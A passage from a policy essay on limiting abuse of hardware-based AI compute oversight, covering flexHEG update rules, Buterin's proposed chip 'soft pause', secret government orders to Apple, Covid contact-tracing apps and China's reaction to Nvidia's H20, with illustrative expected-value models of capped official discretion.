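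The permanent layer could easily reject any update that set the compute threshold below 10^24 operations, because it would only have to compare two numbers. But a later update could leave the threshold alone and change how the device counts operations, or limit the amount of training data instead. To catch this, the layer would have to work out the effect of a whole program. A rule language simple enough for that might be too simple to deal with a new danger. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* called for "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers", which is hard to combine with permanent limits on what they may decide. Petrie and colleagues also see little guarantee that the people in charge would choose to limit their own powers.

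They think early devices could stay closest to the original plan's intent by omitting forced updates. The devices would only verify claims and perhaps enforce binding commitments, in which owners put their own chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. For example, two rival developers could each promise not to exceed a certain training size and check that the other's chips were bound by the same promise. No outside authority would order anything, but a developer that refused to make the promise would not be bound by it.

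Leaving out forced updates also means that updates can loosen the rules but never tighten them. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible because the device doesn't have to determine which rules are stricter. Owners install the updates that give them more options and ignore the rest, so nobody could later impose a reporting duty or a new kind of licence on them.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless say that in many cases the loosen-only rule "is not a reasonable approach", because governments could not add restrictions as the evidence of danger grew. They also could not make owners install a security fix.

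Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which it might work. After a serious incident, governments might agree that advanced AI was dangerous without knowing how dangerous. New chips could then start with a ban on all computations above a moderate size, and the approvers could add exceptions for work that proved safe. At first, these chips might only run approved models in a few data centres, while almost all the world's other compute remained unrestricted. Critics of expandable oversight might prefer this order, because the public would see the strictest version first, and every later change would loosen it. But the approvers could never lower the size limit, and better algorithms might eventually make computations below it dangerous.

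### A pause for everyone or no one

Limits on rules don't always protect individual users. Petrie and colleagues distinguish a ruleset, which would normally be the same for everyone, from a licence for a particular device, which an authority could refuse to renew. Foster's proposed operating licences might give officials this power, depending on how the bill defines them.

One safeguard is to let any of several states issue a valid licence, so that a user's chips would stop only if every state refused, as in a unanimous vote. If five independent states each had a 10 per cent chance of refusing for a bad reason, all five would refuse in only 0.001 per cent of cases. But if each had a 90 per cent chance of refusing a truly dangerous developer, all five would refuse in only 59 per cent of cases.

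Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a way to remove the choice between users. In *d/acc* (2025), a post about how society could defend itself against dangerous technologies, he first considers making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, then proposes a hardware "soft pause" as a stronger measure in case liability isn't enough. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time, so that people can prepare.

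Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with any military. The same signatures would work on every chip, so the bodies could not practically keep one company's chips running without keeping everyone else's running too. The chips could also require proof that the bodies had published their signatures on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.

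Buterin argues that governments tend to exempt their armed forces when they order a shutdown by law, and that a hardware pause would make such exemptions difficult. The scheme would leave out consumer devices, and Buterin expects the nuisance of fetching weekly signatures to discourage extending it to them. The signatures would not reveal what an owner was computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such proposals, quotes an assessment of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven", so it is uncertain whether the scheme would work at this scale.

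The soft pause would prevent officials from withholding signatures from only a dissident, a newspaper or a rival company, but any one of the three bodies could still abuse its power by stopping almost all industrial AI, because all three have to sign for the chips to run. Requiring unanimity therefore makes it easier to stop the chips in Buterin's scheme, although it makes a new flexHEG rule harder to pass. If each body independently had a 10 per cent chance of withholding its signature for a bad reason during a dispute, the chance of an unjustified pause would be 27 per cent (1 − 0.9^3). If two signatures were enough, it would be about 3 per cent.

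A body could demand that one country change its policies and threaten to stop everyone's chips otherwise. It might get its way without carrying out the threat. A pause would do enormous harm, including to the body's own supporters, which would make the threat less believable but would also make the body hesitate in a real emergency.

Buterin deliberately leaves 1 to 10 per cent of compute running, so a pause could still favour whoever owns much of that remainder. Suppose the system stopped 95 per cent of the world's compute, and one country owned two-fifths of the rest on older or secret chips. Its share of working compute would rise from 2 to 40 per cent. Its government might support a pause more for this advantage than for safety.

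Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, since a computation that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. The scheme could stop treating users equally even sooner if a manufacturer gave its next chips a different set of approved signers. Each set of signers could then stop its own chips while the others kept running.

### What no chip design controls

Every limit in these proposals depends on the firmware that checks the signatures. On today's chips, the manufacturer normally writes that firmware alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how Nvidia's H100 contains keys fixed at the factory and checks the signature on its firmware when it starts. If one company could replace the part of a flexHEG device that counted approvals, an order to that company could defeat a five-signature rule. To prevent this, designers would have to make that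 part permanent or divide control of it as well.

The US government has already tried to compel a company in this way. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of the attackers had used. The phone accepted only software that Apple had signed. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to produce a version of that software without certain protections against guessing the passcode. Apple refused and challenged the order, arguing that it would set a precedent for many other phones. The government dropped the case in March after someone else helped it open the phone. No appeals court decided whether the All Writs Act of 1789, the law the government had relied on, allowed such an order. A magistrate judge in New York had ruled in another case that it didn't.

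British law lets the government issue "technical capability notices", which Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group, describes as secret orders that make companies change their services so that the government can use its surveillance powers. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature kept the keys to online data on customers' own devices, so Apple could not read the data even under a court order. According to the digital-rights group EFF (2025), the government issued a notice in January 2025 that meant Apple had to build a backdoor or stop offering the feature in Britain, and Apple withdrew it.

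In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October the Financial Times had reported a new order, said to cover only British users. The public did not get official confirmation that a notice existed until 19 November 2026, as Martin reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The government had argued that confirming it would damage national security. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) write in their judgment that in early 2025 the government wanted even the existence of Apple's legal challenge kept secret. They have not yet decided whether the notice was lawful, and expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, more than two years after the first notice.

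Apple's encryption worked as promised, but British customers still lost it because the government could pressure Apple. A chip with a well-designed cap would be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure. If officials could not persuade enough approvers to sign an abusive rule, they might order the manufacturer to change the firmware that counts the signatures. If the order were secret, the manufacturer might not be allowed to warn its customers.

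Aarne and Petrie suggest that countries that distrust each other could put two supervising processors in each device, designed and built by rival blocs. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. An order to one manufacturer would then not be enough to change the rules unnoticed; the blocs would have to conspire. Aarne and Petrie suggest the added cost might rise from 5 to 10 per cent, which they don't consider prohibitive. But a government that controlled either manufacturer might be able to lock the chips by making the outputs differ.

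It would also help if chips accepted only updates that had appeared in a public record, as Buterin suggests for the weekly signatures. Others would then have a chance to discover any update that a government used on one customer. Without such a record, an approver could sign an update in secret and deny it. Petrie and Aarne observe that anyone can prove an approver signed an update by producing the signature, but that proving it did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its key.

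Even a perfect cap lasts only as long as the chip that contains it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would run for years without the full guarantees of new flexHEG devices. Conversely, if the next generation of chips left out the cap, people with older chips would keep their protection, but those chips would supply a shrinking share of the world's compute.

A government that wanted to escape a cap could therefore wait for new chips and pressure the few companies that design them. Waiting would take too long for a sudden seizure of power, and outside experts could see the change coming if the designs were public, as Petrie and Aarne want. To prevent abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that states add protections to their national laws or even constitutions. A law could require manufacturers to put the same cap in every new generation of chips, but a later legislature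 could repeal it.

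## What limits do to the value of the insurance

Even a cap that no legislature could repeal might be a mistake, because it would also bind a government facing a real emergency. The insurance is meant to let officials tighten a permissive system when evidence of danger appears. The loosen-only rule conflicts most clearly with that purpose, because it protects owners from abusive updates by preventing any tightening.

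### Starting strict

The insurance keeps some value under the loosen-only rule in the case that Aarne and Petrie describe, in which new chips start with strict rules after a major incident and the approvers add exceptions as more kinds of work prove safe. Officials could even add some restrictions later by attaching them to something owners wanted. Suppose a later update contained controls on how people use an advanced model. Research chips could block transfers of the newest models to any chip that could not prove it had the update. Owners could decline the update, but they would have to do without those models.

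Officials could not withdraw an exception under this system, so they have the same reason to hesitate that Arrow and Fisher gave for leaving land wild. Suppose a type of training run has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 10, and a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 50. A permanent exception has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, or −2, so officials should keep the ban. If they could withdraw the exception after a fifth of the harm had occurred, its expected value would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6, and they should grant it. A system that nobody can tighten may therefore stay stricter than one that officials can adjust in both directions.

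The strict start also comes too late for the incident that prompts it. It insures only against whatever happens next.

### Adding abuse to the model

The earlier model of the insurance left out the chance that someone would abuse the system. Let G be the expected gain from preparing, which was 1.2 per cent of L, the loss from an AI emergency. Let k be the share of that gain that remains under a cap. If a is the added chance of abuse, compared with having no system, and H is the harm the abuse would do, the net value is:

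k × G − a × H − cost

Suppose a system without a cap adds a 2 per cent chance of abuse, and that abuse would be half as bad as the emergency (H = 0.5L). The expected harm is 1 per cent of L, which reduces the net value before costs from 1.2 to 0.2 per cent. If a cap on what officials can see keeps 80 per cent of the gain and cuts the added chance of abuse to 0.5 per cent, the net value is 0.96 − 0.25, or 0.71 per cent. A loosen-only rule on a permissive system has a net value of zero, because it gives officials no power to tighten the system, whether to respond to an emergency or to abuse it.

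All these numbers are illustrative, and fairly modest changes reverse the ranking. The table gives net values before costs, as a share of L.

| Assumption changed | No cap | Cap on what officials see | Loosen-only rule, permissive start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.71% | 0 |
| Chance of an emergency is 20%, not 5% | 3.80% | 3.59% | 0 |
| Abuse would do harm of 0.1L, not 0.5L | 1.00% | 0.91% | 0 |
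| Cap keeps 30% of the gain, not 80% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0 |
| Chance of an emergency is 1%, not 5% | −0.76% | −0.06% | 0 |
| Added chance of abuse is 5% without the cap and 2% with it | −1.30% | −0.04% | 0 |

If one assumption changes at a time, the uncapped system becomes the best choice when the chance of an emergency exceeds about 16 per cent, when H is less than 0.16L, or when the cap keeps less than 37.5 per cent of the gain. In the last two rows of the table, the best choice is a system that cannot be tightened, or no system.

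People who fear extinction can justify almost any system by giving L a high value, and those who fear permanent dictatorship can reject almost any system by doing the same with H. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the uncapped system has a net value of −0.8 per cent of L and the capped one 0.46 per cent. People who disagree about compute oversight may therefore agree about the technology and the politics and differ only over which disaster would be worse.

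The most uncertain number is probably the share of the gain that remains under the cap. If the danger comes from very large training runs, a chip can count its own operations, and officials lose little by not seeing anything else about the work. But if nobody knows what the danger will look like, officials may need to examine many kinds of work, and an estimate of 80 per cent for that share is far too high.

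In the model, abuse is also unrelated to emergencies. But a frightened public is likely to ask fewer questions about new restrictions, so abuse may be most likely when tightening is most justified.

### A ceiling on discretion

Economists have studied a similar choice about how much freedom to leave a decision-maker who knows more than the people writing the rules but has a known weakness. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person deciding how much to save. Having many options helps if the person learns of a good reason to spend, but they also expect to be tempted to spend too much, which is a reason to limit those options. The paper finds that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and that under some conditions no other rule is needed.

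Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, reach a similar result for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to stimulate it with unexpected inflation. They find that the best rule is simply a cap on inflation, below which the bank decides for itself. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap should be, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion.

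As a simple example, suppose the right strictness of oversight lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Only officials know the right value, and they always want 20 points more. The harm from a wrong setting is the square of the error. With no ceiling, officials are always 20 points too strict and the harm is 400. The best ceiling is 80, which reduces the average harm to 293. It makes oversight too weak when the right value is above 80, but this does less harm than the excess strictness it prevents. If officials wanted 50 points more than the right value, the best ceiling would be 50, and they would choose 50 every time, leaving them no discretion.

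The argument assumes that officials know something the legislature doesn't, that the legislature knows which way officials are biased and by how much, and that everyone knows the range of possible dangers. The first assumption fits an AI emergency fairly well, because officials may have secret intelligence or confidential test results, but the other two fit badly.

The range of strictness that might be needed matters most. If the example also includes a 1 per cent chance of an extreme danger for which the right strictness is 300, a ceiling of 80 produces an average harm of 774, almost twice as much as having no ceiling. The best fixed ceiling is then 300, which does nothing to restrain officials in ordinary times. A ceiling low enough to prevent everyday abuse would be disastrous in the extreme case.

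A later paper on the savings problem, Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrects two of the original results and shows that the best plan can include "money-burning", a penalty that benefits nobody. A person may then take the most extreme option, but only by accepting the penalty. In the oversight example, suppose that officials could exceed the ceiling of 80 by accepting a penalty of 2,000, and that their loss from missing their preferred setting is the square of the gap. In ordinary times they would gain at most 1,600 by exceeding the ceiling, so they never would. In the extreme case they would gain 57,600, so they would accept the penalty. The average harm, including the penalty, would fall to 314.

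The penalty will deter officials only if it hurts the ones who make the decision, so a pause that hurt only the public would not work. A rule that any emergency restriction must also apply to the government's own data centres might be enough, as might a requirement that the officials who imposed the restriction leave office within a year.

It is also uncertain whether officials will be biased toward too much control of AI or too little. Halac and Yared, who note that fiscal constitutions cannot cover every possible shock, extend the model of Amador and colleagues to governments that are tempted to overspend, so the direction of the bias is clear. With AI, officials may want too much control, as critics fear, or too little, because companies lobby them or because they want to beat a rival country. A legislature worried about too little control would set a minimum, like the minimum saving in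 the original model, perhaps by requiring location checks that no official could waive. A legislature worried about both would need a minimum and a maximum.

### Contact-tracing apps with and without a cap

Governments faced a version of this choice during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they built phone apps to find people who had been near someone infected. Singapore's TraceTogether used Bluetooth to record encounters between users' phones, or between small tokens for people who preferred not to use a phone. Each device kept encrypted records for 25 days. If a user caught the virus, the government could collect the records and identify the user's contacts.

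In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period" (Vulcan Post, 2021). On 4 January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could also demand it for criminal investigations. The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, explained that Singapore's criminal procedure code already let the police order people to produce any data, and admitted that he had not thought of the code when he made his promise. The system had gained a new purpose without any change to the app or the law. A general power to demand evidence could also open a chip register to uses it was not created for.

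The government responded with a bill, described in *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The bill restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and causing death. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The restriction would override any other law, which closed the gap that Balakrishnan had missed.

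The broken promise seems to have driven away very few people. TraceTogether had reached 78 per cent of residents before the disclosure. In the following month, 350 people asked the government to delete their data while more than 390,000 joined, according to Mothership (2021). Balakrishnan (2021) reported in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* that by the end of April, about 92 per cent of people over the age of six had joined and only 1,155 had asked to leave.

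These figures are weak evidence of trust because Singapore had made people use the app or token to enter shops, restaurants and schools. Balakrishnan also had to appeal to people who had installed the app but switched off Bluetooth, which the app needed to record anything. The owner of a data centre could likewise formally comply with an unpopular check while making it useless.

Apple and Google designed a system with a much firmer limit. Each phone broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes and stored the codes it received from other phones. A user who tested positive could agree to publish the codes their phone had sent. Other phones downloaded these and looked for matches themselves, so the health authorities never learned who had met whom.

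The National Health Service (NHS) wanted a central database for England and Wales to allow more analysis. But phones kept suspending its first app when nobody was using it, and only Apple and Google could fix this. The NHS gave in and launched an app on their system in September 2020.

In April 2021 the NHS tried to expand what its Covid app collected, and Apple and Google blocked the update. It would have asked infected users to upload a list of the places they had visited, so that the app could warn other visitors automatically. Users would have had to agree to share the list, but the companies' rules did not allow the system to share location data with health authorities, according to Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?*. Meyer (2021), in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*, adds that Scotland had avoided the problem by putting the same feature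 in a separate app. The cap held against a democratic government in a real emergency, but only on the companies' own system. The Open Rights Group supported the companies' decision but thought people should worry about their power over the government.

### What the capped app achieved

The app worked despite the cap. About 16.5 million people, or 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly in its first three months. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) gives two estimates of how many cases it averted. The first, 284,000, comes from a model that combined the number of warnings, the share of warned people who later tested positive (about 6 per cent) and a guess at how well people kept to quarantine. The second, 594,000, comes from comparing neighbouring areas that were similar except in how many people used the app. About 1.9 million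 cases occurred in the same period.

Nobody had assigned the app to some areas and withheld it from others, so the estimate from comparing areas may include the effects of other precautions. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two estimates. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues later estimated that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year (*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, 2023).

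The cap also allowed tightening that required no new kind of information. On 29 October 2020 the NHS changed the app's settings to warn more of an infected person's contacts. The number of warnings per case rose 2.9-fold, and the estimated share of cases prevented rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. A compute regulator could similarly be allowed to lower a threshold but not to ask for new kinds of information.

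The limits did make the app less useful to health agencies. The NHS had no automatic way to warn visitors to a risky venue, and by 20 January 2021 it had issued alerts for only 226 venue events. Kendall and colleagues describe the app's data as anonymised, aggregated and minimal. It did not show whether people were infected when the app warned them, and nobody could tell how many of them human contact tracers had also reached. Partly for such reasons, the researchers' estimate of cases averted ranges from 450,000 to 1.4 million. A health agency deciding whether to spend more on the app or on human tracers would have had little evidence to guide it.

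Singapore's tracers could see people's contacts. TraceTogether and other digital tools helped them cut the average time needed to trace those contacts from four days to less than one and a half. This doesn't show which design saved more lives, because it measures speed rather than cases prevented.

The cap also did not guarantee that people would use an app. Downloads reached 32 to 45 per cent of the population in Germany, Switzerland and Finland but only 15 to 19 per cent in Spain, Italy and France, according to *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*. Spain and Italy used the Apple–Google system but did no better than France, which had a centralised app. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* notes that in many countries fewer people installed an app than earlier surveys had suggested. In England and Wales, the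 number of active users grew to 18 million by July 2021, after some venues had to record their visitors and the app offered an easy way to check in. Convenience and compulsion may have affected uptake at least as much as privacy did.

### How a cap can win acceptance

A cap can add to a system's value if it persuades more people to take part. A contact-tracing app covers an encounter only if both people use it. If users mix at random with everyone else, 28 per cent uptake covers about 8 per cent of encounters (0.28^2), and doubling uptake to 56 per cent would raise coverage to about 31 per cent. For health officials, an increase that large could justify losing a lot of information about each encounter.

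Compute oversight depends more on the consent of legislatures, large buyers and foreign governments than on millions of volunteers, but a similar calculation applies. Even apart from the risk of abuse, a cap that keeps 80 per cent of the gain is worth having if it makes a government at least 1.25 times as likely to adopt the system. If the cap raises the chance of adoption from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, the expected gain from preparing rises from 0.48 per cent of L (1.2 × 0.4) to about 0.58 per cent (0.96 × 0.6).

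China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 chip shows how fear of later tightening can cause trouble before any tightening happens. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export rules, but the Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain possible "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

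The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said that unnamed American experts had claimed Nvidia already had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The Chip Security Act had not advanced in Congress since it was introduced in May, and it did not require remote shutdown. But a buyer who expects to use a chip for years has to consider what its own government or the seller's might do in that time.

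The location checks themselves would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It also cites estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia could easily lose more than that in sales if foreign customers stopped trusting its chips and switched to Chinese competitors such as Huawei.

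NVIDIA responded in August 2025 that its chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. It opposed permanent controls that the owner could not remove, but accepted software for diagnosing faults and measuring performance, as long as it ran with the customer's "knowledge and consent". It also distinguished a kill switch from features such as "find my phone", which the owner controls.

Nvidia's statement was a promise rather than a cap. Nvidia signs its own firmware, so even a customer who believed the statement could worry about what a later update might contain. Nvidia later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. That doesn't contradict the statement, because the tool is not a kill switch and customers know about it. But "consent" means less when a company that refuses may lose its supply of chips, and a suspicious regulator could reasonably ask what else might become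 compulsory.

A cap would be more credible if outsiders could examine the hardware and confirm that it could sign a location check but could not carry out a command to stop. This would be difficult to confirm for any chip whose manufacturer can replace its firmware. Even such a cap might not have satisfied China, since its government wants to rely less on foreign chips and had its own reasons to discourage purchases. The episode is good evidence that a possible expansion can damage trust, but weaker evidence that a cap would repair it. Buyers in countries with no comparable chip industry to protect, such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, might be easier to reassure.

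### Designs between the extremes

Between a system that officials can tighten without limit and one that they cannot tighten at all, several designs keep part of the insurance.

| Design | What officials can do in an emergency | What an abusive official could do | When the insurance fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what officials see, but not what they can stop | Block any computation that the chip itself can recognise | Shut down lawful computing without spying on it | Only a human inspector could recognise the danger |
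| Let officials check, but not stop | Find out who has broken a rule and punish them | Demand answers and punish refusal | The harm comes faster than the punishment |
| Let officials stop a whole region | Stop every chip in an area | Harm a region, but not a single user in it | The dangerous project is in a region that officials cannot afford to stop |
| Protect chips that run approved models | Stop research and the training of new models | Stop research, but not a hospital's AI service | An approved model turns out to be dangerous |
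| Let quick restrictions expire unless confirmed | Impose any restriction for a short time | The same | The approvers cannot agree to continue |

The first design suits people who fear surveillance more than interruption. It protects a journalist's data but not the journalist's access to computing. Because it limits what officials can see, they may not be able to tell which of a thousand data centres is training a dangerous model. If the chips cannot detect it either, officials may have to stop the chips in all of them.

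The second design has the opposite weakness. Petrie and Aarne note that if devices only report how owners use their chips, updates can be voluntary, because each report also shows which rules the device was following. But a chip that only reports will continue a forbidden computation until someone intervenes.

Among rival states, checking for violations without blocking them may still be safer. If one state is caught cheating, the others can abandon the rules immediately. They might need time to free their own chips if the chips enforced the rules, and the cheating state could build up a lead in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie think enforcement would be better if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage or a catastrophe, which they did not consider particularly plausible in 2025.

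The regional design uses the landmark servers that check a chip's location. A chip would lock if it could not prove that it was close enough to an authorised server. Aarne and Petrie observe that whoever owned the servers could choose where chips worked but could not discriminate between devices. That protection depends on how large an area each server covers. If a server covered a whole city, locking the chips there would affect a newspaper and a bank alike, but if it covered only one company's site, its owner could in effect shut off that company alone.

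Protecting approved models through a baseline ruleset mainly reduces H, the harm from abuse. The insurance would lose little of its value if the danger came from training new models, but almost all of it if the danger came from a model already in use, because officials could not withdraw their approval.

Restrictions that expire come closest to keeping the insurance fast while limiting abuse. With five independent approvers, for example, any three could impose a restriction for 30 days, and continuing it would take four. If the approvers had the same chances of signing as in the earlier example and each voted the same way both times, 99.1 per cent of justified restrictions would start and 91.9 per cent would continue. Of the abusive ones, 0.9 per cent would start and 0.05 per cent would continue past the first month. However, about 7 in 100 justified restrictions would lapse while the danger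 continued.

In such a system, the chip would have to return to its previous rules when a restriction expired, although a flexHEG device normally won't install an older version. It would also have to reject a repeat of the same restriction for some time. Otherwise, three approvers could renew it every month, much as presidents renew national emergencies. Blocking repeats would be dangerous, though, if the emergency returned during that time.

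Short emergency restrictions also require frequent updates. If owners have three months to install an update, many will not install a 30-day restriction before it expires. For a restriction to take effect in time, every chip would need to fetch a new authorisation perhaps once a week, even in years without an emergency. Petrie and Aarne warn that very frequent renewals are a significant burden on operators.

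If expiry kept 90 per cent of the gain and reduced the harm from abuse from 0.5L to 0.1L, but left abuse just as likely, the net value would be 1.08 − 0.2, or 0.88 per cent of L, slightly better than the 0.71 per cent for the cap on seeing. But the harm does not always depend on how long the abuse lasts. A government that wanted to silence an opposition party's AI service before an election might need only the first 30 days.
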